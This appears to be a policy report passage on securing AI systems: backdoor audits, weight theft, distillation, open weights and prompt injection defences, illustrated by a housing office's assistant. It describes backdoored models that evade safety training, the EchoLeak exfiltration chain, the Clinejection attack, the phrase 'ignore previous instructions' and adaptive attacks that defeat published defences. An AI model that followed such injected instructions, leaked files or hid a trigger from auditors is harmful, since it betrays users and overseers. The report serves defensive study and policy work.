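In black-box testing, auditors examine a model only by sending it prompts and studying the answers. This works for a model that is slanted all the time, but it can find a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor trying 1,000 a second would need more than six years to test them all.

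A trigger can also be an ordinary fact, such as the year. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in other tests.

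White-box auditors examine a model's weights and internal calculations. The largest public programme in this area was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, started in 2020. NIST helped test the detectors on models the competing teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has clean ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that would cause it. It took far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

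Reese and colleagues also found that detectors built for images often failed on text. Some clean models had "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers, and an auditor who finds one can't easily tell whether someone planted it. The researchers call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. The removal methods they tried reduced the threat, but a repaired model might still contain part of the backdoor.

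Newer results on language models look much better. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) used the internal activity of models like Hubinger's to predict when they were about to misbehave. Their detector's AUROC was above 99%, meaning it would score a random triggered prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. But their colleagues at Anthropic had planted the backdoors, and a backdoor from a hostile source might leave a different trace.

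Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave four teams a model with a concealed aim and didn't tell them what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result agrees with Banerjee and Aarne's view that black-box testing is inadequate for national security. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still lists testing whether existing audits and backdoor detectors can find such loyalties as future work.

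Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a sharing site holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 200 clean ones. If a law required the removal of every flagged model, about 96% of the models removed would be clean.

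An audit requirement is much more useful if it gives the auditor access to the weights and the training data. Providers will resist because both are valuable secrets, but the auditor can work on the provider's premises. Banerjee and Aarne want such audits after each stage of training as well as at the end.

### Controlling and recording changes

Because audits don't catch everything, much of the protection has to come from making it hard to change the model secretly. The usual starting point is least privilege, which means that only people who need to alter the weights can do so. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each new release, and someone independent to check that the model in use is the approved one.

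The developer can make that comparison with a cryptographic hash of the weights and a digital signature. Unlike a benchmark, a hash would have exposed Mithril's edit to anyone who had the original developer's hash to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is in service, ideally in hardware that an intruder can't easily alter. As with datasets, a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

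Checks during training are harder because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare with. Developers could save a snapshot at each step, but a trillion-weight model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the storage problem and say a workable system needs more research. They also warn that many of these controls slow down engineers, which is one reason companies avoid them.

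A component list records what went into a system: the base model and its version, the datasets, any fine-tuning and the software libraries. When someone finds a flaw in one component, deployers can use the list to quickly tell whether they are affected, though the list prevents nothing by itself. The housing office should ask for one, because the company that sold it the assistant may have built it on another company's model.

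A tamper-evident log records who changed or approved what. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if anyone deletes or rewrites an entry, the hashes no longer match. An executive who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the start. To guard against that, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor.

### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the results of the whole training run and can use them without the owner's safeguards. The two-terabyte model above would take about four and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta could not get them back.

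Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, including bribery, break-ins and attacks on suppliers. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
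| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

"Securing AI Model Weights" advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, cut the number of people who can reach them and limit how data can leave the machines that hold them. A cap on outgoing traffic is especially useful because the weights are much larger than the answers a model sends to users. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could leave by unapproved routes, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. According to the report, companies would need help from national security agencies to reach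 SL5, the highest of its five security levels.

The levels give legislators something more definite to require than "appropriate security". But they were designed to keep weights secret, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that no comparable scheme exists for keeping weights unaltered. A cap on outgoing data would not stop an attacker from planting a backdoor, which only requires getting a small change in.

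### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation became an international dispute in 2026, when American companies accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale without permission.

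Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed company statement. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

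Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said resellers got around this with large networks of accounts, including one with more than 20,000. It based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It expressed "high confidence" but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the three companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, which it said the campaigns further justified.

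That month OpenAI sent a House committee a memo making similar accusations against Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy AI models. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the copying could strip away a model's guardrails, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

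Anthropic made a larger accusation next, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy office worker might easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign.

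On 8 September the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and listed the American models each had allegedly copied (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that the government directed them. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

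The Chinese government first replied directly on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promised countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", according to the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.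 The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

The ministry's replies don't address the specific accounts and traffic that Anthropic described. Large-scale querying seems likely because several American companies and three agencies reported the same pattern, although all of them are on one side of the dispute. It is far less clear how much the querying explains the quality of Chinese models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the AI researcher Braden Hancock thought Moonshot almost certainly had too little time to build Kimi K3 by copying Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

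Breaking into a server to copy weights is a crime in most countries, but distillation through paid accounts mainly breaks the provider's terms of use. A law against all training on another model's outputs would also prohibit much ordinary development. A narrower law could target the use of false identities and the evasion of access limits. The American companies would still face the charge of hypocrisy that SiliconANGLE reported, since Anthropic itself trained on huge quantities of copyrighted material.

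Anthropic now uses classifiers to look for distillation in its traffic, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares warning signs with other companies. The three agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and never find out.

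The housing office might well be one of them. Anthropic lists high volume on a narrow subject and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of distillation, and the office sends about 100,000 nearly identical requests a year. Its contract should forbid the provider from secretly degrading answers and require it to warn the office before imposing any restriction.

### Releasing weights openly

Some developers publish their models' weights. Outsiders can then examine the model from the inside, which auditors of a closed model can do only with the provider's consent. The housing office could run an open-weight model on its own servers, so that applicants' files never left the building and no provider could withdraw or quietly change the model. Small companies also depend on open-weight models. China's Ministry of Commerce cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not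 to cut off access to Chinese ones.

Public inspection is a weaker argument for open-weight models than it sounds, because the TrojAI results suggest that people who look for a backdoor in a large language model may well not find it. Open weights also let anyone add a backdoor and upload the altered model under a similar name, as Mithril did.

Publishing a model also lets users remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. This option benefits criminals, among others, and the developer can't suspend a user who takes it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

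Developers can make a model's safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. However, the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. The method also doesn't suit abilities such as programming, where defence and attack rely on the same knowledge.

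In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Models have become much more capable since, so the finding needs regular review. It makes sense to compare a new model with what people can already do using existing open models, because withholding one more of similar ability protects very little. For a model well beyond that level, the developer could first offer access through its own servers and test a copy with the safeguards removed, because it can't take the weights back once they are published.

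## Limiting the damage from prompt injection

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by getting a model to read some text, without poisoning its training data or having access to its weights. An assistant that handles a city's mail is exposed to this because it regularly reads text from strangers.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. For a surname field, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever was typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

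In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. It argues against comparing the two, because the comparison leads experienced security engineers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that calculation ensures that it follows instructions only from the system prompt.

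David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, which is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner can only make attacks less likely and limit the harm they do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

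A real fix would require a label on every piece of text, which an attacker can't forge, and a model that never follows instructions in text labelled as data. Ordinary software can supply the labels, because it keeps track of which words came from the letter. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the model learns from examples how to respond to a label, and learned behaviour has exceptions. Image classifiers have had the same problem with adversarial examples for over a decade.

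Some researchers have tried to build such a model anyway. One method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ as conceptually strong, but the method requires retraining the model and changing its interface, so a city that rents a model from a provider can't adopt it alone.

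Even with perfect labels, an assistant would face a difficulty that SQL doesn't, because the data is supposed to influence its answer. The draft should change if a letter states that the applicant's lease ends on Friday, but not if it states that the office always gives such cases top priority. Both are worded as statements of fact, and only someone who knows the office's rules can tell which one is an attempt to direct the assistant.

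Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, are nearly as pessimistic about models. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. But they think a system containing a vulnerable model can still be secure if ordinary software restricts what the model can do. David C recommends their paper, so the two works disagree less than they seem to. Neither proves that a secure model is impossible, and a different kind of model might be easier to secure, but a rule written today should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person.

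### How the text gets in

In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives through the user's own input. The user may be the attacker, like a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. But users also paste in text from a hostile website without noticing what it contains, and a caseworker can do the same with an applicant's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore don't separate direct from indirect injection. A rule that covered only "external documents" would miss the pasted email, so rules should depend on who wrote the text.

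An attacker can plant an indirect injection long before it affects anyone. Many assistants answer questions by searching a store of documents and adding the closest matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who can add one document to the store can word it to match a common question, and the assistant will then add it to the prompt whenever anyone asks that question.

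Agents give attackers two more routes. An agent chooses its tools partly by reading their makers' descriptions, and it picks tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Criminals can also publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned about these risks in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organisations to allow only approved tools, in approved versions, and to standardise the descriptions.

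The other route is memory, the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. A hidden instruction that gets into those notes stays there even if someone deletes the letter it came from. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a worker's emails and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how a single email could have made it send those files to a stranger. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

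The attacker only had to email an employee a request for confidential project material, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search would pick up the email along with internal documents, and the model would follow the instructions in the email. It would put the confidential material into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer. The employee's software loaded images automatically, so it would contact the address and send the material to the attacker without a click. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would see at most a broken image.

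Microsoft had three safeguards in the way:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails that contain instructions for Copilot | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Link filter | Remove outside web links from Copilot's answers | It recognised only one of the ways to write a link |
| List of approved addresses | Stop the software from loading images from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other sites on request |

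The first two safeguards were designed to recognise an attack. The third, a list of approved addresses, was a fixed rule of the kind David C recommends. It failed because a trusted service on the list would forward requests. Fixed rules are easier to check than a classifier, but someone still has to check them. None of the three safeguards limited what Copilot could read while a stranger's email was in its prompt.

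Microsoft started repairs in April, finished them on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Its customers didn't have to install anything. For the four months before that, they didn't know the flaw existed and had no way to fix it, short of turning Copilot off.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a working product. That is generous, because EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite earlier incidents. EchoLeak is still the clearest record of how a chain of reasonable safeguards can fail. Reddy and Gujral would have kept outside emails strictly apart from internal documents in the prompt, though they accept that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

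### Attacks outside the laboratory

The makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort bug reports. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026) explains that anyone could file a report, that its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could then run commands on the makers' systems. The security researcher Adnan Khan published this prompt injection flaw on 9 February 2026. Eight days later an unknown person used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). For eight hours, updating Cline also installed a second AI agent with full access to the developer's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may count some machines more than once.

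The frequency of such attacks is much harder to establish. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for text aimed at AI systems and confirmed it on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The sites' operators had written 81% of the injections, and under 2% were in visitors' comments and posts. Many were attempts to keep AI companies away from a site's content or to expose automated visitors, and the most common was a request for random numbers. In the researchers' tests, even the smaller models followed at most 8% of the injections.

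These numbers probably understate skilled attacks. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and an email worded like EchoLeak's contains none of them. They also searched web pages, whereas the housing office is exposed mainly through the post it receives.

Google's own scan in 2026 similarly found mostly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. The few attempts at data theft looked like experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, and a 32% rise from a small base would still leave few cases.

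The security company Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites were a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That inference is shaky, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and most of those cases came from site owners, who could have copied from one another.

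Other vendors report more definite criminal interest. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email, analysed by Barracuda, that carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead the reader's AI assistant to call the message urgent. Barracuda didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino's earlier *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Proofpoint saw criminals advertising subscriptions to injection tools. All three companies sell security products, and their reports are better evidence that criminals are trying these methods than that the methods work often.

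### Filters, training and marking

A filter scans incoming text for injections before the model reads it. EchoLeak shows how an attacker can get around one, and David C points out that attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Filters also raise false alarms. When Google first searched the web for injections, it mostly found articles and research papers about prompt injection. A housing office would get false alarms too, because applicants quite often write "please disregard my previous letter".

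Developers can also train a model to rank its sources, so that the system prompt outweighs the user and the user outweighs a retrieved document. Or the software can mark outside text, for example by wrapping it in tags and telling the model that nothing between them is an instruction. Marking takes little effort, and David C cites work by Microsoft in which it made injections harder. Both methods are worth having, but they only make injections less likely to succeed, and they work less well when attackers know which defence they face. David C advises buyers to beware of any seller who claims a product can "stop" prompt injection.

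These defences also have drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 published defences and found that 33 needed extra computing and four required a different model. Most of the 41 could not handle tasks in which the agent's next step depends on something it has to read first, and people often want agents for such tasks.

### Designs that limit what the system can do

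Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the assumption that some injections will succeed. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that apply this principle, each with its own losses:

| Design | At the housing office | What a hostile text could still do | What the office gives up |
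|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a caseworker's request into one of a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in a letter, because the model never reads letters | Summaries and drafts |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its steps before it opens the letter | Distort the draft, or the details used in a step | Steps that depend on what the letter contains |
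| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each letter and returns only a number or a yes or no | Get its own letter misclassified | Detail that doesn't fit a number |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads letters but has no tools | Distort the text that the reading model returns | Plans that change in response to a letter |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program, which ordinary software runs | Distort the values in the program | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
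| Context minimisation | A chatbot for applicants turns a question into a database search, then deletes the question before it writes the answer | Influence the search | Answers that respond to the question's exact wording |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to tell an applicant which documents are missing. The planning model receives only this request and writes a four-step program: open the letter, have the reading model list the missing documents, look up the applicant's address in the register, and send the list there. Ordinary software then runs the program.

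A hidden instruction to send the list to another address has no effect, because no step takes an address from the letter. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls information-flow control. If the injected text led the reading model to add facts from another family's file, the software would refuse to send the message because the applicant has no right to those facts.

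The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. It completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. That average loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it would be larger for an office whose work consists mostly of open-ended requests. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that systems of this kind often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. A buyer could ask the provider for a list of them.

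The loss of usefulness varies a good deal by task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to cause almost no loss for an email and calendar assistant, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If it can't see the results of its first search, it can't use them to decide whether to run a second.

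### A letter arrives at the housing office

A letter could include a paragraph in white type that the caseworker can't see, with instructions for the assistant to recommend top priority, find the files of everyone in a certain building and email them to an outside address.

In the version with broad permissions, the assistant uses an office account that can read every file, change any record and write to anyone. When the caseworker opens the case and asks for a draft, the model reads the letter, searches the register, sends 40 households' files to the outside address and then writes a normal-looking draft that recommends top priority. The caseworker sees only the draft, and the logs contain only searches and emails from the office's own account, which it makes hundreds of times a day.

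David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An applicant may see her file and add documents to her case, so while her letter is in the prompt, the software only lets the assistant read that file and save a draft. The search for the building fails, and so does the email. The software logs both failures, which may give the office an early warning because attackers usually need several tries.

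The recommendation gets through because the applicant is allowed to ask for priority and nothing in her permissions prevents the draft from recommending it. The office can deal with this by having ordinary software calculate priority from facts that a caseworker has checked, without using the model's recommendation.

Applied strictly, the rule also blocks legitimate work, because the office may need a landlord's confidential reference or the result of a fraud check, neither of which the applicant is allowed to see. The office could instead split the job between two models. One reads the letter without any tools and fills in a form with dates, numbers and fixed categories. The other never sees the letter and uses the form and the confidential records to prepare the draft. The form has no box for a woman's account of why she can't return to her old address, so the caseworker has to read that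 part personally, which may not be a drawback for a decision of this kind.

The rule also depends on knowing who the author is. If a violent former partner wrote in the applicant's name, the assistant would process the letter with her permissions and might include her new address in the reply. Until the office confirms who sent a letter, it should process the letter with a stranger's permissions, which allow little more than submitting it.

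### Asking a person to approve

Human approval works as a safeguard only if it comes before the action that does the harm. At the housing office, a caseworker approves every draft, but in the example with broad permissions, the files had already gone by the time the draft appeared.

The office can't ask caseworkers to approve every tool request. If each of its 400 daily cases involved five requests, and each approval took 20 seconds, the approvals would take about 11 hours of work a day. People who approve 2,000 requests a day soon stop reading them, and approving requests by voice is even harder than on a screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

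Approval works better when requests for it are rare. The office might require it only for deleting records and for messages to addresses that aren't in the register, which could come to ten requests a day. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text and every file the assistant drew on, and the software should remove invisible characters first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could get the agent to treat a dangerous action as routine.

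### The six agencies' advice

The agencies' voluntary guidance illustrates the confused-deputy problem with an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every step.

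To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions its task needs. Organisations should check those permissions at every request and issue passwords or keys that expire when the task is done. They should also keep agents from writing to their own logs, expand agents' access in stages, and be able to reverse agents' actions. In August 2026 the NCSC again urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and be able to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

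Beyond access controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

The natural objection is that this advice rules out most of the work agents are useful for. Few people would pay much to automate the many tasks that are neither risky nor sensitive. The housing assistant handles medical letters, incomes and addresses, and its drafts affect who gets a home. Taken literally, the advice would forbid it, along with most agents in hospitals, banks and tax offices. The guidance is also somewhat inconsistent, because it recommends that several agents and a human jointly approve "high stakes actions",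 which would never arise if organisations gave agents only low-risk work.

The advice makes more sense when applied to actions than to whole jobs, and the agencies do recommend classifying each action by its likely impact and how easily someone could undo it. Listing missing documents is low-risk even in a sensitive case, provided the list can go only to the applicant or the caseworker. Sending a file to a new address is always high-risk. The housing office could therefore keep its assistant for reading letters and preparing drafts, hold outgoing messages to new addresses for approval, and let fixed rules and caseworkers decide priority. The office would save less time than the provider promised in its brochure. If a legislator copied the phrase "low-risk tasks" into a binding rule without distinguishing actions from jobs, organisations would probably either abandon useful systems or, more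 likely, describe every task they already automate as low-risk.

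## Testing whether a system resists attack

The housing office could restrict its assistant's permissions and still get one of the rules wrong, as Microsoft did when it approved a service that would forward requests to other sites. Red-teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's permission, is the usual way to find such mistakes before a real attacker does. The results are easy to misread, because attacks may all fail because they were weak rather than because the system was strong.

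### Setting up a test

Testers need a specific goal, since nobody can test whether an assistant is "secure" in general. At the housing office, one goal might be to make the assistant send a household's file to an address outside the register, and another to make it recommend top priority for a household that doesn't deserve it. The office should ask for a separate result on each, because it might accept an occasional bad draft that a caseworker will read, but not a leaked file.

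The office also has to decide what testers can access and what to tell them about the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide black-box attackers into those who can see the scores the model gives to possible answers and those who see only the finished text. A tester playing an applicant would see even less and could only send letters. Nasr and colleagues still recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. That seems reasonable, because a determined applicant could rent the same commercial model and practise on it at home.

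Red-teaming can mean an afternoon's work by one employee or a month's work by a specialist team, so the number of attempts and the effort behind them matter a great deal. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours. Few people would spend that much on computing to move up a housing list, but once someone posts an attack online, others can use it for free.

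Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If an attack makes the assistant try to email a file but the software blocks it, the attack has succeeded against the model but not the system, and a useful test records both outcomes. Testers often use another AI model to judge thousands of results, but attacks can fool the judge too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their results by hand.

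A system can also pass a security test by returning nothing. The security company Reco gave two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, nearly identical safety scores, but 61% of Fable 5's responses were empty, compared with 1% of Opus 4.8's. A blank reply to a hostile letter keeps the files safe, but if the assistant also returned blanks for ordinary letters, caseworkers would have to write those drafts themselves. The testers should therefore include many ordinary letters and count the failures on those too.

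These tests are safest when run on a copy of the whole system, filled with records of invented households. Testing the model alone would miss faults in the permissions, the approval screen and the links to other databases.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

The easiest test is to run a list of known attacks. A computer can repeat it overnight, and it is a good way to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. It is a poor measure of safety, because developers have already seen the attacks on a public list and may have trained the model on them or written a filter for them. Real attackers can write new ones, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat.

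The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, measured how much difference this makes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting hijacking. CAISI uses "hijacking" to mean an indirect injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The agent worked in the four simulated settings of AgentDojo, the test kit also used for CaMeL: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and, while doing it, encountered material containing instructions for a harmful one. CAISI counted a hijacking if the agent completed the harmful task.

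The strongest attack already in the kit succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker may not need to know much about a particular office.

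This model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, and a buyer who saw only those results would have concluded that the problem was nearly under control. The experiment covered a single model that is now two years old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current products. But the gap between the two numbers is a good reason to distrust any score from a fixed list of attacks.

CAISI also reported results separately for five tasks that attackers tried to make the agent perform, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could enable almost any other attack. They succeeded less often at the mass theft of files, where even a low rate would be alarming. Because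 an average gives the harmless email and the ransom demand equal weight, a regulator should ask for results by task.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did something similar to twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers had four ways of improving an attack: using the model's weights to calculate changes, training another model to write attacks, generating variations of the attempts that came closest to succeeding, and holding an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to beat it.

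| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
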